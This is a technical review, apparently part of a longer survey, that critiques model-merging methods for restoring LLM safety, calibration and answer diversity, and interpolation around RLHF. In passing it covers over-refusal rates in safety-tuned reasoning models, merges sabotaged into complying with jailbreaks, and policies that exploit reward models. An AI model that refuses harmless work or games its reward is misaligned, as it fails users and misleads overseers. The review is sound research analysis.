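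It is less clear that the cosine test is responsible. ρ can't detect whether an update opposes the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe a low score as a sign that the update is either opposed to that direction or at right angles to it. Replacing ΔW with −ΔW also replaces CΔW with −CΔW, which leaves the angle between them unchanged. An update that undid half of the alignment training in a matrix would therefore get the same score as one that strengthened it by half.

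Choosing layers by a simpler rule based on distance, instead of the cosine, reduced Llama 3.1's GSM8K score to 42.1%. That is more than 30 points below the model's score before any fine-tuning, so something besides the choice of layers probably went wrong. Blending the same number of randomly chosen matrices would be a better comparison. If random choices did nearly as well as the cosine, most of the benefit would come from the safe sibling, and a developer could skip the cosine test.

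SafeMERGE also requires training to make the safe sibling. This takes little data, and one sibling can be merged with many fine-tuned versions of the same model.

### Giving a reasoning model a safe sibling

None of the models so far wrote long chains of thought. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, merged models that do, and they found that ordinary merges often ruin them. They made the safe parents by fine-tuning instruct models on safety data with LoRA. The reasoning parents were DeepSeek's distilled models at four sizes, plus a version of QwQ. These are the main results at 14 billion parameters:

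| 14B model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Harmful requests fulfilled | Safety of reasoning (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe parent | 75.7% | 76.6% | 20.0% | 6% | 4.84 |
| Reasoning parent | 86.4% | 92.4% | 63.3% | 21% | 4.56 |
| Linear | 50.6% | 80.8% | 13.3% | 10% | 4.47 |
| Task arithmetic | 82.0% | 81.0% | 36.7% | 9% | 4.25 |
| TIES | 79.8% | 70.0% | 6.7% | 56% | 4.25 |
| DARE | 64.9% | 77.8% | 16.7% | 3% | 4.80 |
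| ReasonAny | 85.4% | 83.2% | 46.7% | 3% | 4.77 |

Task arithmetic here means adding 30% of each parent's task vector to the base model. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection, and a separate language model scored how safe the reasoning was.

The most quoted result is the linear merge's collapse on GSM8K, where it scored 50.57% against 86.43% for the reasoning parent. Yet the same merge solved 80.8% of the much harder competition problems in MATH500, which a model that had lost its ability to reason wouldn't do. It more likely wrote its answers to GSM8K's school problems in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, a fault similar to the stray reasoning tags in the Qwen3 merges. The fall on AIME, from 19 problems solved to 4, is better evidence of lost reasoning.

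ReasonAny tries to avoid the collapse by giving each parent its own set of weights. It runs 100 mathematics examples through the reasoning model and 100 preference examples through the safe model. For each weight, it averages the absolute value of the loss gradient. It then selects the 5% of weights with the smallest gradients in the reasoning model and the 5% with the largest gradients in the safe model.

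Suppose a weight is 0.22 in the base, 0.28 in the reasoning model and 0.19 in the safe model. The merged weight is 0.28 if only the reasoning selection includes it, 0.19 if only the safety selection does, and 0.22 if both or neither do.

ReasonAny scored 85.44% on GSM8K and gave harmful answers no more often than its safe parent. Junyao Yang and colleagues say it recovers 98.85% of the reasoning performance, but that figure is only its GSM8K score divided by the reasoning parent's. On AIME, ReasonAny solved 14 problems and the reasoning parent solved 19. The merges did worse on AIME at every model size, and across all five pairs the reasoning parents solved 85 of 150 problems while the merges solved 56, about a third fewer. Other merging methods lost far more, so ReasonAny is an improvement, but a developer who chose a reasoning model for hard problems would notice the difference.

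### Does reasoning live in the quiet weights?

The selection rule depends on the claim that reasoning ability sits in the weights with the smallest gradients. This is surprising because, to a first-order approximation, changing these weights should affect the loss least.

Junyao Yang and colleagues support the claim in two ways. First, gradients on long chains of thought in the reasoning models were smaller than gradients on short chains in ordinary models. Second, when they added only the low-gradient 10% of the reasoning changes to Qwen2.5-7B, the model scored 83.18% on GSM8K, whereas adding the high-gradient changes broke it.

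Both findings have simpler explanations. A model trained on long chains of thought already predicts them well, so its loss on them is low and its gradients shrink. The experiment that added the low-gradient changes mainly shows that they do no damage. The safe 7B parent scored 69.42% on GSM8K without any reasoning training, so a good score on school problems doesn't require changes from the reasoning model.

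Another experiment in the paper counts against the claim. Without the safety selection, the 7B merge still scored 86% on GSM8K but solved only 5 AIME problems, compared with 10 for the full method. If the low-gradient weights carried the reasoning, the merge should have done better without the safe parent's changes. The safe parent started as an instruct model, so some of the merged model's skill may come from ordinary instruction tuning.

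ReasonAny also changes at most 10% of the weights and leaves the rest at the base model's values, which may be why the merged model stays coherent. Unlike the pruning that ruined the Qwen3 models, ReasonAny doesn't scale up the surviving changes, so the merged model stays close to a working one.

### Whether the pairs share a base

Task-vector methods subtract a base model from both parents, so both parents need to come from that base. Junyao Yang and colleagues assume that they do. At 7B, they subtract Qwen2.5-7B from both parents, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The "reasoning" task vector therefore also contains the differences between the mathematics model and the general one.

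This could explain why the ordinary merges did so much worse at 7B. TIES and DARE scored under 1% on GSM8K there, compared with 79.8% and 64.9% at 14B, where the distilled model's listed base is the general Qwen2.5-14B. The settings also hurt the ordinary merges, because Junyao Yang and colleagues ran DARE with a drop rate of 90% and took the other methods' settings as fixed, while trying nine combinations for their own.

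The 14B results are a better guide than the 7B results, which have other problems. Nearly all of the ordinary 7B merges with the safe parent have the same GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC (school science) scores as merges with a biomedical parent, often to two decimal places. Two tables also give different safety scores for what should be the same ReasonAny model.

A low rate of harmful answers is evidence of safety only if the model can still answer ordinary questions. The 7B DARE merge fulfilled 0% of the harmful requests, but it could barely produce language, and a classifier that looks for harmful content finds none in gibberish.

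### Little evidence on reinforcement learning

Four of the five reasoning parents are distilled models. The fifth is QwQ-32B-Preview, which appears as QwQ-32B in parts of the paper. Qwen trained the final QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning, but it may have trained the preview differently.

With this parent, ReasonAny scored 91.1% on GSM8K, down from 95.4%, and solved 11 AIME problems, down from 16. Its harmfulness score (lower is safer) fell from 1.72 to 1.20, the same as the safe parent's. The HarmBench results for this pair are unusable because the column repeats the scores from another test.

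The linear merge scored 15.2% on MATH500. Han Wu and colleagues had averaged QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, and their merged model still scored 90.4% on the same test. The two studies merged different pairs of models, but the gap suggests that averaging QwQ with a relative doesn't necessarily destroy its reasoning.

There is still no good test of whether merging restores refusals that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removed. Researchers could run one with Olmo 3's published checkpoints by merging the finished Think model with its checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning and counting refusals at several values of λ. The RL-Zero models wouldn't work because they start from a raw base model.

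### How an unsafe parent passes on its fault

Merging can spread a fault as well as repair one. A 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues found that one misaligned parent can largely determine how safe the merged model is, according to *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025). The merged model then gives more toxic answers and complies with more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), while its scores on ordinary tasks hardly change.

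Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. Take the model's score for starting a refusal and subtract its score for starting to comply. Let the result be +4 in the safe parent and −4 in the reasoning parent, and suppose that it changes evenly with λ. At λ = 0.5, it is zero and the model refuses half the time. At λ = 0.8, a ratio that worked well for reasoning in the Qwen3 merges, it is

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2.4

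and the model refuses only about 8% of the time. To reach even odds at that ratio, the safe parent would need a score of +16. This is a reason to train a sibling specifically for safety instead of using an ordinary instruct model.

One bad parent can also outweigh several good ones, because the merge follows the average of the parents' scores rather than the majority. In an invented example, two parents score +4 and a third scores −4, so the average is +1.3 and the merge usually refuses. If the third scores −12 instead, the average is −1.3 and the merge usually complies. Real scores won't change so evenly.

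When every parent refuses harmful requests, the merge usually does too. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tests merges of all ten pairings of five task-specific models based on aligned Llama 2 models. Without any attack, the merges complied with almost none of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. This is a weak test, because the requests are blunt and Llama 2 refuses them easily. Sabotage can also make a merge unsafe even when, as in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), each parent refuses harmful requests on its own.

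Merging can produce a model that is less safe than either parent. The 14B TIES merge in the table fulfilled 56% of the harmful requests, while its parents fulfilled 6% and 21%. At 32B, a TIES merge fulfilled 46%, while its parents fulfilled 4% and 26%.

The base model, to which TIES adds the parents' changes, probably caused this. Junyao Yang and colleagues discarded 90% of those changes and scaled the rest down to 30%, so the result was mostly a base model that had not been trained to refuse. DARE discarded just as many changes but scaled up the rest, and its 14B merge fulfilled only 3% of harmful requests. In any method that works on task vectors, the base is effectively an extra parent, and heavy trimming increases its influence.

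### Putting a safety constraint on the merge

Roy and colleagues propose AlignMerge, which treats the merge as an optimization problem. They look for a change δ from an aligned instruct model that minimizes

Σ wₖ ‖δ − Δₖ‖² + a ‖Pδ‖² + b [max(0, A_min − A)]²

Δₖ is the change from the instruct model to parent k, and wₖ is that parent's weight. The projection P keeps only the part of δ that lies along directions where small changes strongly affect the model's predictions on safety examples. A is an alignment score, A_min is the lowest score Roy and colleagues want to allow, and a and b set the strength of the penalties.

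The first term keeps the merge close to its parents. Roy and colleagues measure the distance to each parent with Fisher information, but they use the same Fisher weighting for every parent, so the weighting cancels out. Without the penalties, the best δ is therefore Σ wₖΔₖ, an ordinary linear merge. Any protection has to come from the penalties or from giving safer parents more weight.

The second term shrinks changes in sensitive directions. Suppose the linear merge would change such a direction by 0.04, and the penalty has three times the weight of the term that keeps the merged model close to its parents. Minimizing (δ − 0.04)² + 3δ² gives δ = 0.01, a quarter of the original change. In insensitive directions, the full change of 0.04 remains.

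This penalty applies equally to changes that make the model safer, so using it assumes that the instruct model is already good enough to stay close to. The last term does depend on the direction of the change, but it has no effect once the alignment score reaches the minimum.

In their tests on Llama 3 8B, Roy and colleagues merged an instruct model and a safety-tuned model with task specialists:

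| Model | Toxic answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 18.4% | 73.5 |
| Safety-tuned model | 6.1% | 69.2 |
| Specialist 1 | 25.8% | 79.1 |
| Specialist 2 | 24.1% | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 78.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8% | 77.4 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 79.6 |

The plain average stays close to the specialists in both columns, even though one of its parents is very safe. Roy and colleagues also read the models' answers to jailbreaks and found that the ordinary merges tended to behave like their most permissive parent, which fits Hammoud and colleagues' finding.

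AlignMerge looks clearly better here, and removing either penalty raised the toxic answers to about 14%. The weak point is the alignment score, which measures how well safe and unsafe examples separate in the model's internal activations. Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model kept this kind of separation but refused less, so a merge could meet the minimum score and still comply with harmful requests. The drop in toxic answers is more persuasive, but it was measured on instruct models and specialists, and models that produce long chains of thought may behave differently.

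### Over-refusal and the chain of thought

The main results for all four merging methods don't include how many harmless requests the models refused, so some of the added safety may be over-refusal. Good GSM8K scores don't rule this out, because even a model that refuses too readily has no reason to refuse grade-school math problems.

A sibling merge risks refusing harmless requests, because its safe parent may refuse too much. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 36% and 41% of a set of harmless requests, up from 1.6% before the training. Merging one of them back into the original model might reduce these refusals, but it might reduce refusals of harmful requests just as quickly. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that the merging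 techniques of the time didn't resolve this conflict.

A reasoning model's final answer is also only part of its output. The model may refuse after working out the dangerous instructions in its chain of thought, which many products let users read. Recent safety training, such as *SAVeR²* (2026), therefore evaluates the reasoning separately. The SafeMERGE tests couldn't have done so because they stopped every answer at 512 tokens, before most reasoning models finish thinking.

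Of the four methods, only ReasonAny was tested with a separate safety score for the reasoning. In those tests, the 14B linear and task-arithmetic merges fulfilled fewer than half as many harmful requests as the reasoning parent, but their reasoning scored as less safe than either parent's. The reasoning scores differ by a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale and come from one language model, so the differences need confirming. If they hold up, a developer who checks only the final answers could ship a merge that refuses more often but whose visible reasoning is less safe.

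## Restoring calibration and variety of answers

A base model rarely refuses requests, so merging with one is a poor way to restore safety. But its confidence usually matches its accuracy closely, and its answers vary more between attempts. Post-training weakens both properties, so merging a model with its base might restore them.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

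ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives six answers with 95% confidence and gets three of them right, a gap of 0.45. It gives the other four with 55% confidence and gets two right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.29.

A low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence figures are useful. This model was right half the time in both bins, so it would have an ECE of 0 if it gave every answer 50% confidence. Those figures would be calibrated, but they wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

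### How post-training changes confidence and variety

Hu and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of eight models on MMLU-Pro, using the probability a model assigns to its chosen option as its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the base models and between 0.19 and 0.66 for the instruct models. Some instruct models were more accurate than their base versions and others were less accurate, by about five points at most.

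The instruct models were more confident. On GPQA, the average confidence of the Gemma-3 models rose from around 40% to over 90%, but the accuracy of the 12B model fell from 34.7% to 33.6%.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same problem. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362.

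Guo and colleagues offer an explanation for overconfidence that fits supervised training. Once a network gets almost all its training examples right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident in those answers. In one of their image classifiers, accuracy on new images improved while the predicted probabilities got worse.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's range of answers, even when several are equally good. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove this for a simplified model that chooses between several correct methods and one wrong one. Suppose it uses method A 50% of the time and method B 30% of the time, and makes a mistake the other 20%. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average reward is 0.8. A method's score changes, on average, in proportion to its probability times its advantage over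 that average:

- Method A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10
- Method B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06

Method A gets the bigger boost only because the model already used it more. As this repeats, with chance favouring one method or another, the model ends up using a single method almost every time.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the same simplified setting, the penalty prevents the collapse but keeps the correct methods in their original proportions, here 5 to 3. It can't bring back variety that the model lost before reinforcement learning began.

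### Merging an instruct model with its base

Hu and colleagues merged base and instruct models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families at values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9, mainly with SLERP. These are the SLERP results for Gemma-3-12B:

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.5% | 32.4% |
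| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

At λ = 0.5, the merge is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and has half the instruct model's ECE. Hu and colleagues call merges like this Pareto-superior, but that is true only for these two measures. The same merge scores almost 30 points lower than the instruct model on IFEval, where it fails more than half the prompts, and 13 points lower on MATH Level 5. Hu and colleagues plot IFEval against calibration and describe the result as a trade-off, yet they also suggest λ = 0.5 as a default.

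The merge at λ = 0.9 is a much better bargain. It gains 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro, lowers ECE by about a fifth and loses less than a point on each of the other tests. Unfortunately, this doesn't carry over to every model. The next table compares each instruct model with its SLERP merge at λ = 0.9:

| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.8% → 28.5% | 0.64 → 0.53 | 70.4% → 60.8% | 38.1% → 37.2% |
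| Gemma-3-27B | 47.8% → 49.8% | 0.48 → 0.34 | 80.6% → 77.6% | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 37.8% | 0.47 → 0.27 | 58.0% → 48.2% | 37.5% → 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% → 45.0% | 0.45 → 0.28 | 71.4% → 56.8% | 49.0% → 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7% → 37.7% | 0.19 → 0.06 | 73.0% → 39.2% | 19.9% → 15.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B becomes almost as well calibrated as its base model, but its IFEval score nearly halves. The Qwen models lose over a quarter of their MATH score.

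Some of the IFEval scores look unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B at λ = 0.8, the SLERP merge scored 58.0% and the linear merge 36.4%, although the two scored almost the same on every other test. At λ = 0.9, their IFEval scores differed by less than 0.2 points. SLERP and linear merges of such similar parents also have almost the same weights. A difference in how the researchers formatted the prompts or ended the answers could explain the gap. If so, some of the lost instruction-following might be easy to recover.

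Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning pushes a model into a narrow, overconfident minimum of the loss and that merging moves it back towards a flatter region, but they didn't measure flatness. A simpler explanation follows from the earlier first-order argument that a merge approximates an ensemble. Blending a confident model with a less confident one should give intermediate confidence, and ensembles often beat their members on accuracy. Gemma-3-12B fits this explanation well, since its ECE of 0.265 at λ = 0.5 is close to its parents' average of 0.279. Qwen2.5-7B does better than its parents' average, with an ECE of 0.148 against 0.257.

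The claim that merging helps larger models more is weakly supported. The best merges of Gemma-3-12B and 27B beat their instruct parents on MMLU-Pro by over four points, while the best 4B merge gained less than one. But among the Qwen models, the largest gain was about five points at 3B, and the 7B model gained under three. The gains are also smaller when measured against the better parent, at 1.9 points for Gemma-3-12B and 2.5 for 27B.

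### What the merge does to safety

Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests, ToxiGen and WMDP, on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Safer models score higher on ToxiGen. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so safer models score lower on it.

| λ | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
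| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Mixing a tenth of the base model into Gemma (λ = 0.9) lowers its ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2. The merge loses about two thirds of the ToxiGen gain from post-training and recovers about a fifth of the lost calibration, so it is a bad choice for a developer who cares about what ToxiGen measures.

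The paper claims that no merged model is less safe than the base model, but its own results contradict this. All nine Qwen merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3. The differences are small enough to be noise, and neighbouring merges are nearly the same model, so nine low scores are weaker evidence than they seem. I read them as showing that the merges are no safer than the base, which is still a poor result. On WMDP, every Gemma merge scored as less safe than both parents, probably because merging improved the model's multiple-choice answers generally, as it did on MMLU-Pro.

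ToxiGen may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Hu and colleagues describe it as a test of generative toxicity, but the software they used normally runs it as a yes-or-no question about whether a statement is hateful. Gemma's score stays at almost exactly 43.2 from λ = 0 to 0.5, as you would expect if the model gave the same answer every time. Neither test measures how often a model refuses a harmful request.

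They also argue that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. But Gemma's base model follows only 19.4% of IFEval's instructions, while the merge at λ = 0.9 follows 76.2%. A model that follows instructions and has weaker safeguards could be more useful for causing harm than a base model. A developer deciding whether to release a merge should compare it with the instruct model it would replace.

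### Temperature scaling

The standard fix for overconfidence, temperature scaling, doesn't change the model's weights. It divides the model's scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. If a question has two options with scores of 4 and 0, the model's confidence in the first is 98%. With T = 4, the scores become 1 and 0, and confidence drops to 73%. The first option still has the higher score, so the model's answer and its accuracy stay the same.

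Developers choose T using a set of questions with known answers, which takes a fraction of a second once they have the model's scores. Guo and colleagues found that this worked well. For one image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, it reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Hu and colleagues object that temperature scaling needs labelled questions for each task and can't improve accuracy or open-ended writing, but they don't report a measured comparison. The first objection is weak because merging also requires a developer to test λ carefully, as the results above show. The objection about accuracy is fair, but merging improves accuracy by a few points on some multiple-choice tests and comes with losses elsewhere.

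The objection about open-ended writing is stronger. On NoveltyBench, which rewards varied and useful responses to open-ended prompts, some merges of Gemma-3-12B balanced variety and usefulness better than either parent. The best merge also scored 20.4 on SimBench, which tests predictions of how groups of people will answer questions, compared with 18.2 for the instruct model and 7.7 for the base.

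If a developer only needs reliable probabilities for a familiar kind of question, temperature scaling is the better choice, since it doesn't reduce instruction-following or safety. Merging makes more sense if the developer wants more varied output, and temperature scaling can be applied to the merged model as well.

### Calibration after a chain of thought

In these multiple-choice tests, the models answer without writing out any reasoning. When a reasoning model does write out a chain of thought, that text often determines the answer, so the probability of the final letter can be close to 100% even if a second attempt would have reached a different conclusion.

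A developer can also measure confidence by asking the model how sure it is, or by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares answer probabilities with agreement in models that process images and text. Reasoning worsened the calibration of answer probabilities in most cases, with one model's ECE rising from 0.047 to 0.200 on a visual mathematics test. But it improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. A merge that improves the calibration of one measure may therefore not improve the other.

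*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence scores cluster on a few values, which right and wrong answers share. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that longer reasoning can inflate these scores.

The most relevant merging test comes from Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, a paper mainly about training models to judge their own answers. They trained six models with STaR, a method that samples solutions to mathematics problems and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. Then they merged each model back towards its starting point, trying values of λ in steps of 0.2 and reporting the best. To measure confidence, they let the model write a solution, asked it whether the answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". These are the ECE results:

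| Model | Before STaR | After STaR | Merged | STaR with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.515 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.377 | 0.344 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.240 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.190 | 0.117 |

Merging barely changed calibration, and temperature scaling did better on all six models. STaR had done little damage to calibration in most cases, so the merge had little to restore. Qwen3-4B is the informative case because its ECE almost tripled during training. The merge reversed less than a fifth of that increase, while temperature scaling reversed about two thirds.

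This result is discouraging for merging, but it comes from LoRA fine-tuning on correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 merge suggested earlier for testing refusals could also test calibration after RLVR, using both answer probabilities and agreement between samples.

### Variety and pass@k

Researchers often measure variety in mathematics by giving a model several attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability ρ on each attempt, then

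pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts, the first model's pass@4 is 94%, but the second model's is still 50% because it repeats the same mistake on the second problem.

Training can push a model toward solving each problem either almost every time or almost never. Dang and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on worked solutions to mathematics problems for ten passes through the data, sampling 100 answers to each test problem at several points during training. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early.

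Their repair is an ancestor merge at λ = 0.5 between a late checkpoint and the one saved after the first pass. The merged models had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. When a majority vote or a reward model picked one of several answers, the merged Gemma-2-2B did 5 to 7% better on MATH500 than the final checkpoint.

The choice of ancestor probably matters a lot. After one pass, a model has already learned to write worked solutions, so both parents approach a problem in much the same way. A raw base model differs far more from its instruct version, which may be why merging the two weakens instruction-following so much. A developer who wants better calibration could try an early post-training checkpoint as the other parent, though Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

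Raising the temperature while a model writes also makes its answers more varied. This uses the same division by T as temperature scaling, but applies it to each token as the model samples it, so it changes the answers as well as the confidence. Unlikely tokens, including bad ones, become more common, which raises pass@k but lowers pass@1. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B's ordinary checkpoints did not reach the final merge's pass@k at any temperature up to 1.6.

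There is less evidence for larger models. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes on 114,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, pass@k never fell, although it rose more slowly after the third pass. Merging the checkpoints from the third and fifth passes still improved both pass@1 and pass@k, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is suggestive at best. Ten passes through the same data is also a lot, and a developer who trains for less time may have less variety to recover.

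The merged checkpoints were also better starting points for reinforcement learning. GRPO reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the merge than when it started from an early or late checkpoint. This makes sense because GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. *TailSFT* (2026) supports the point with a different method, filtering the fine-tuning data to preserve variety. Its checkpoints reached a higher pass@1 after GRPO in every matched comparison, by 1.2 to 3.9 points, even though the coding checkpoints started out behind.

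Whether merging can restore variety after reinforcement learning is a separate question, and studies differ on how much variety is lost. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports that GRPO raised average accuracy on single attempts from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the trained models solved about 96% and the base model 98%, a gap that could be due to chance. But in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell below the base model's after about 300 training steps and kept falling.

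A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems and finds that some that the base model failed in all 256 attempts become solvable during training, while others stop being solvable. Ideally, a merged model would solve both groups.

There is some evidence that a model can keep most of the accuracy gained from reinforcement training without losing variety. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which a base model writes the solutions, except for a small number of tokens chosen by the reinforcement-trained model. In one test, this combination had a pass@1 of 27.2%, close to the trained model's 28.3%, and a pass@256 of 72.5%, compared with 66.8% for the trained model and 68.3% for the base. However, this method needs both models at once and chooses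 between them token by token, which a fixed average of their weights can't do.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) interpolates between the weights of two models trained from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. One was trained with ordinary GRPO, and the other was rewarded for solving a problem at least once in eight attempts. The interpolated models formed a smooth curve from better pass@1 to better pass@100. A developer could use this method to choose a balance between the two measures after training, but it requires two reinforcement learning runs instead of one.

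## Averaging policies trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the merges so far combined models whose training had already ended. Developers can also make merging part of reinforcement learning, where the model in training is called a policy. They can average a policy with its own earlier versions or with other policies that started from the same weights. Researchers designed the best-known methods in 2023 and 2024 for RLHF, in which a learned reward model scores the answers.

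### Reward and KL divergence

A reward model only estimates what people prefer. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a policy trained on that estimate alone may drift far from its starting model and exploit the estimate's weaknesses. This can lead to over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes answers written by the trained policy π, compares how likely each one is under π and under the starting model π₀, and averages the logarithm of that ratio:

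KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

KL is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. If the starting model picks each of two answers half the time and the trained policy picks the first one 90% of the time, the KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. For a longer answer, the contributions of the tokens add up.

In RLHF, developers usually train the policy to maximize

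reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_anchor)

The anchor is usually the starting model, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to it. Researchers plot reward against KL and prefer the method that reaches a higher reward at the same KL.

This plot measures the risk of over-optimization but can't show whether it has happened. Finding that out requires an independent check of the answers by human raters or a second reward model that wasn't used in training.

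### Interpolating between the models before and after RLHF

The simplest method is an ancestor merge. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested it on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They fine-tuned the model on chat transcripts, then trained it on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, mostly by rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

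Lin and colleagues compared interpolation with other remedies, including early stopping, penalties for changing the weights, LoRA and distillation from the starting model. Every remedy gave up some reward to preserve ability, but interpolation offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also beat mixing pretraining text into the RLHF data on two of the three kinds of test. The added text was four times the size of the RLHF data but only about 0.03% of the pretraining data, so it may not have covered many of the abilities at risk.

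They also tried interpolating only some layers and leaving the rest as they were after RLHF. Interpolating the first 8 of the 26 layers improved both the reward and the ability scores. They argue that early layers hold basic features, such as representations of words, that chat and translation both need, so averaging gives each task a more varied set of useful features. This is plausible, but the supporting proof covers a simplified classifier with one layer of features.

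The full method, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each block of layers its own ratio:

θₖ = (1 − λₖ) θₖ,before + λₖ θₖ,after

It has three steps:

1. Choose an overall λ and divide the layers into three blocks.
2. Sample answers from the finished RLHF model.
3. Adjust the three ratios to make those answers as likely as possible, while keeping the average ratio at λ.

With λ = 0.4, for example, the blocks might end up at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Without the fixed average, the search would tend to stay near λ = 1, because the RLHF model already gives its own answers a high probability. The search also cannot distinguish that model's good behavior from its bad behavior, so it may choose ratios that preserve both.

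The separate ratios gave a better trade-off than a single ratio, both with rejection sampling and with DPO. Using six or nine blocks instead of three raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, making the overall trade-off slightly worse. This is a reason for caution about methods that fit dozens of ratios to a single reward, such as GRIP.

The method also worked on two larger models that other developers had trained with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Zephyr-7B-β's win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma's rose from 11.3% to 11.5%. Their reading comprehension scores improved by 1.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. The larger gain in win rate is equivalent to about ten of the benchmark's 805 prompts, so it is safer to conclude only that merging recovered a little ability without making the answers worse.

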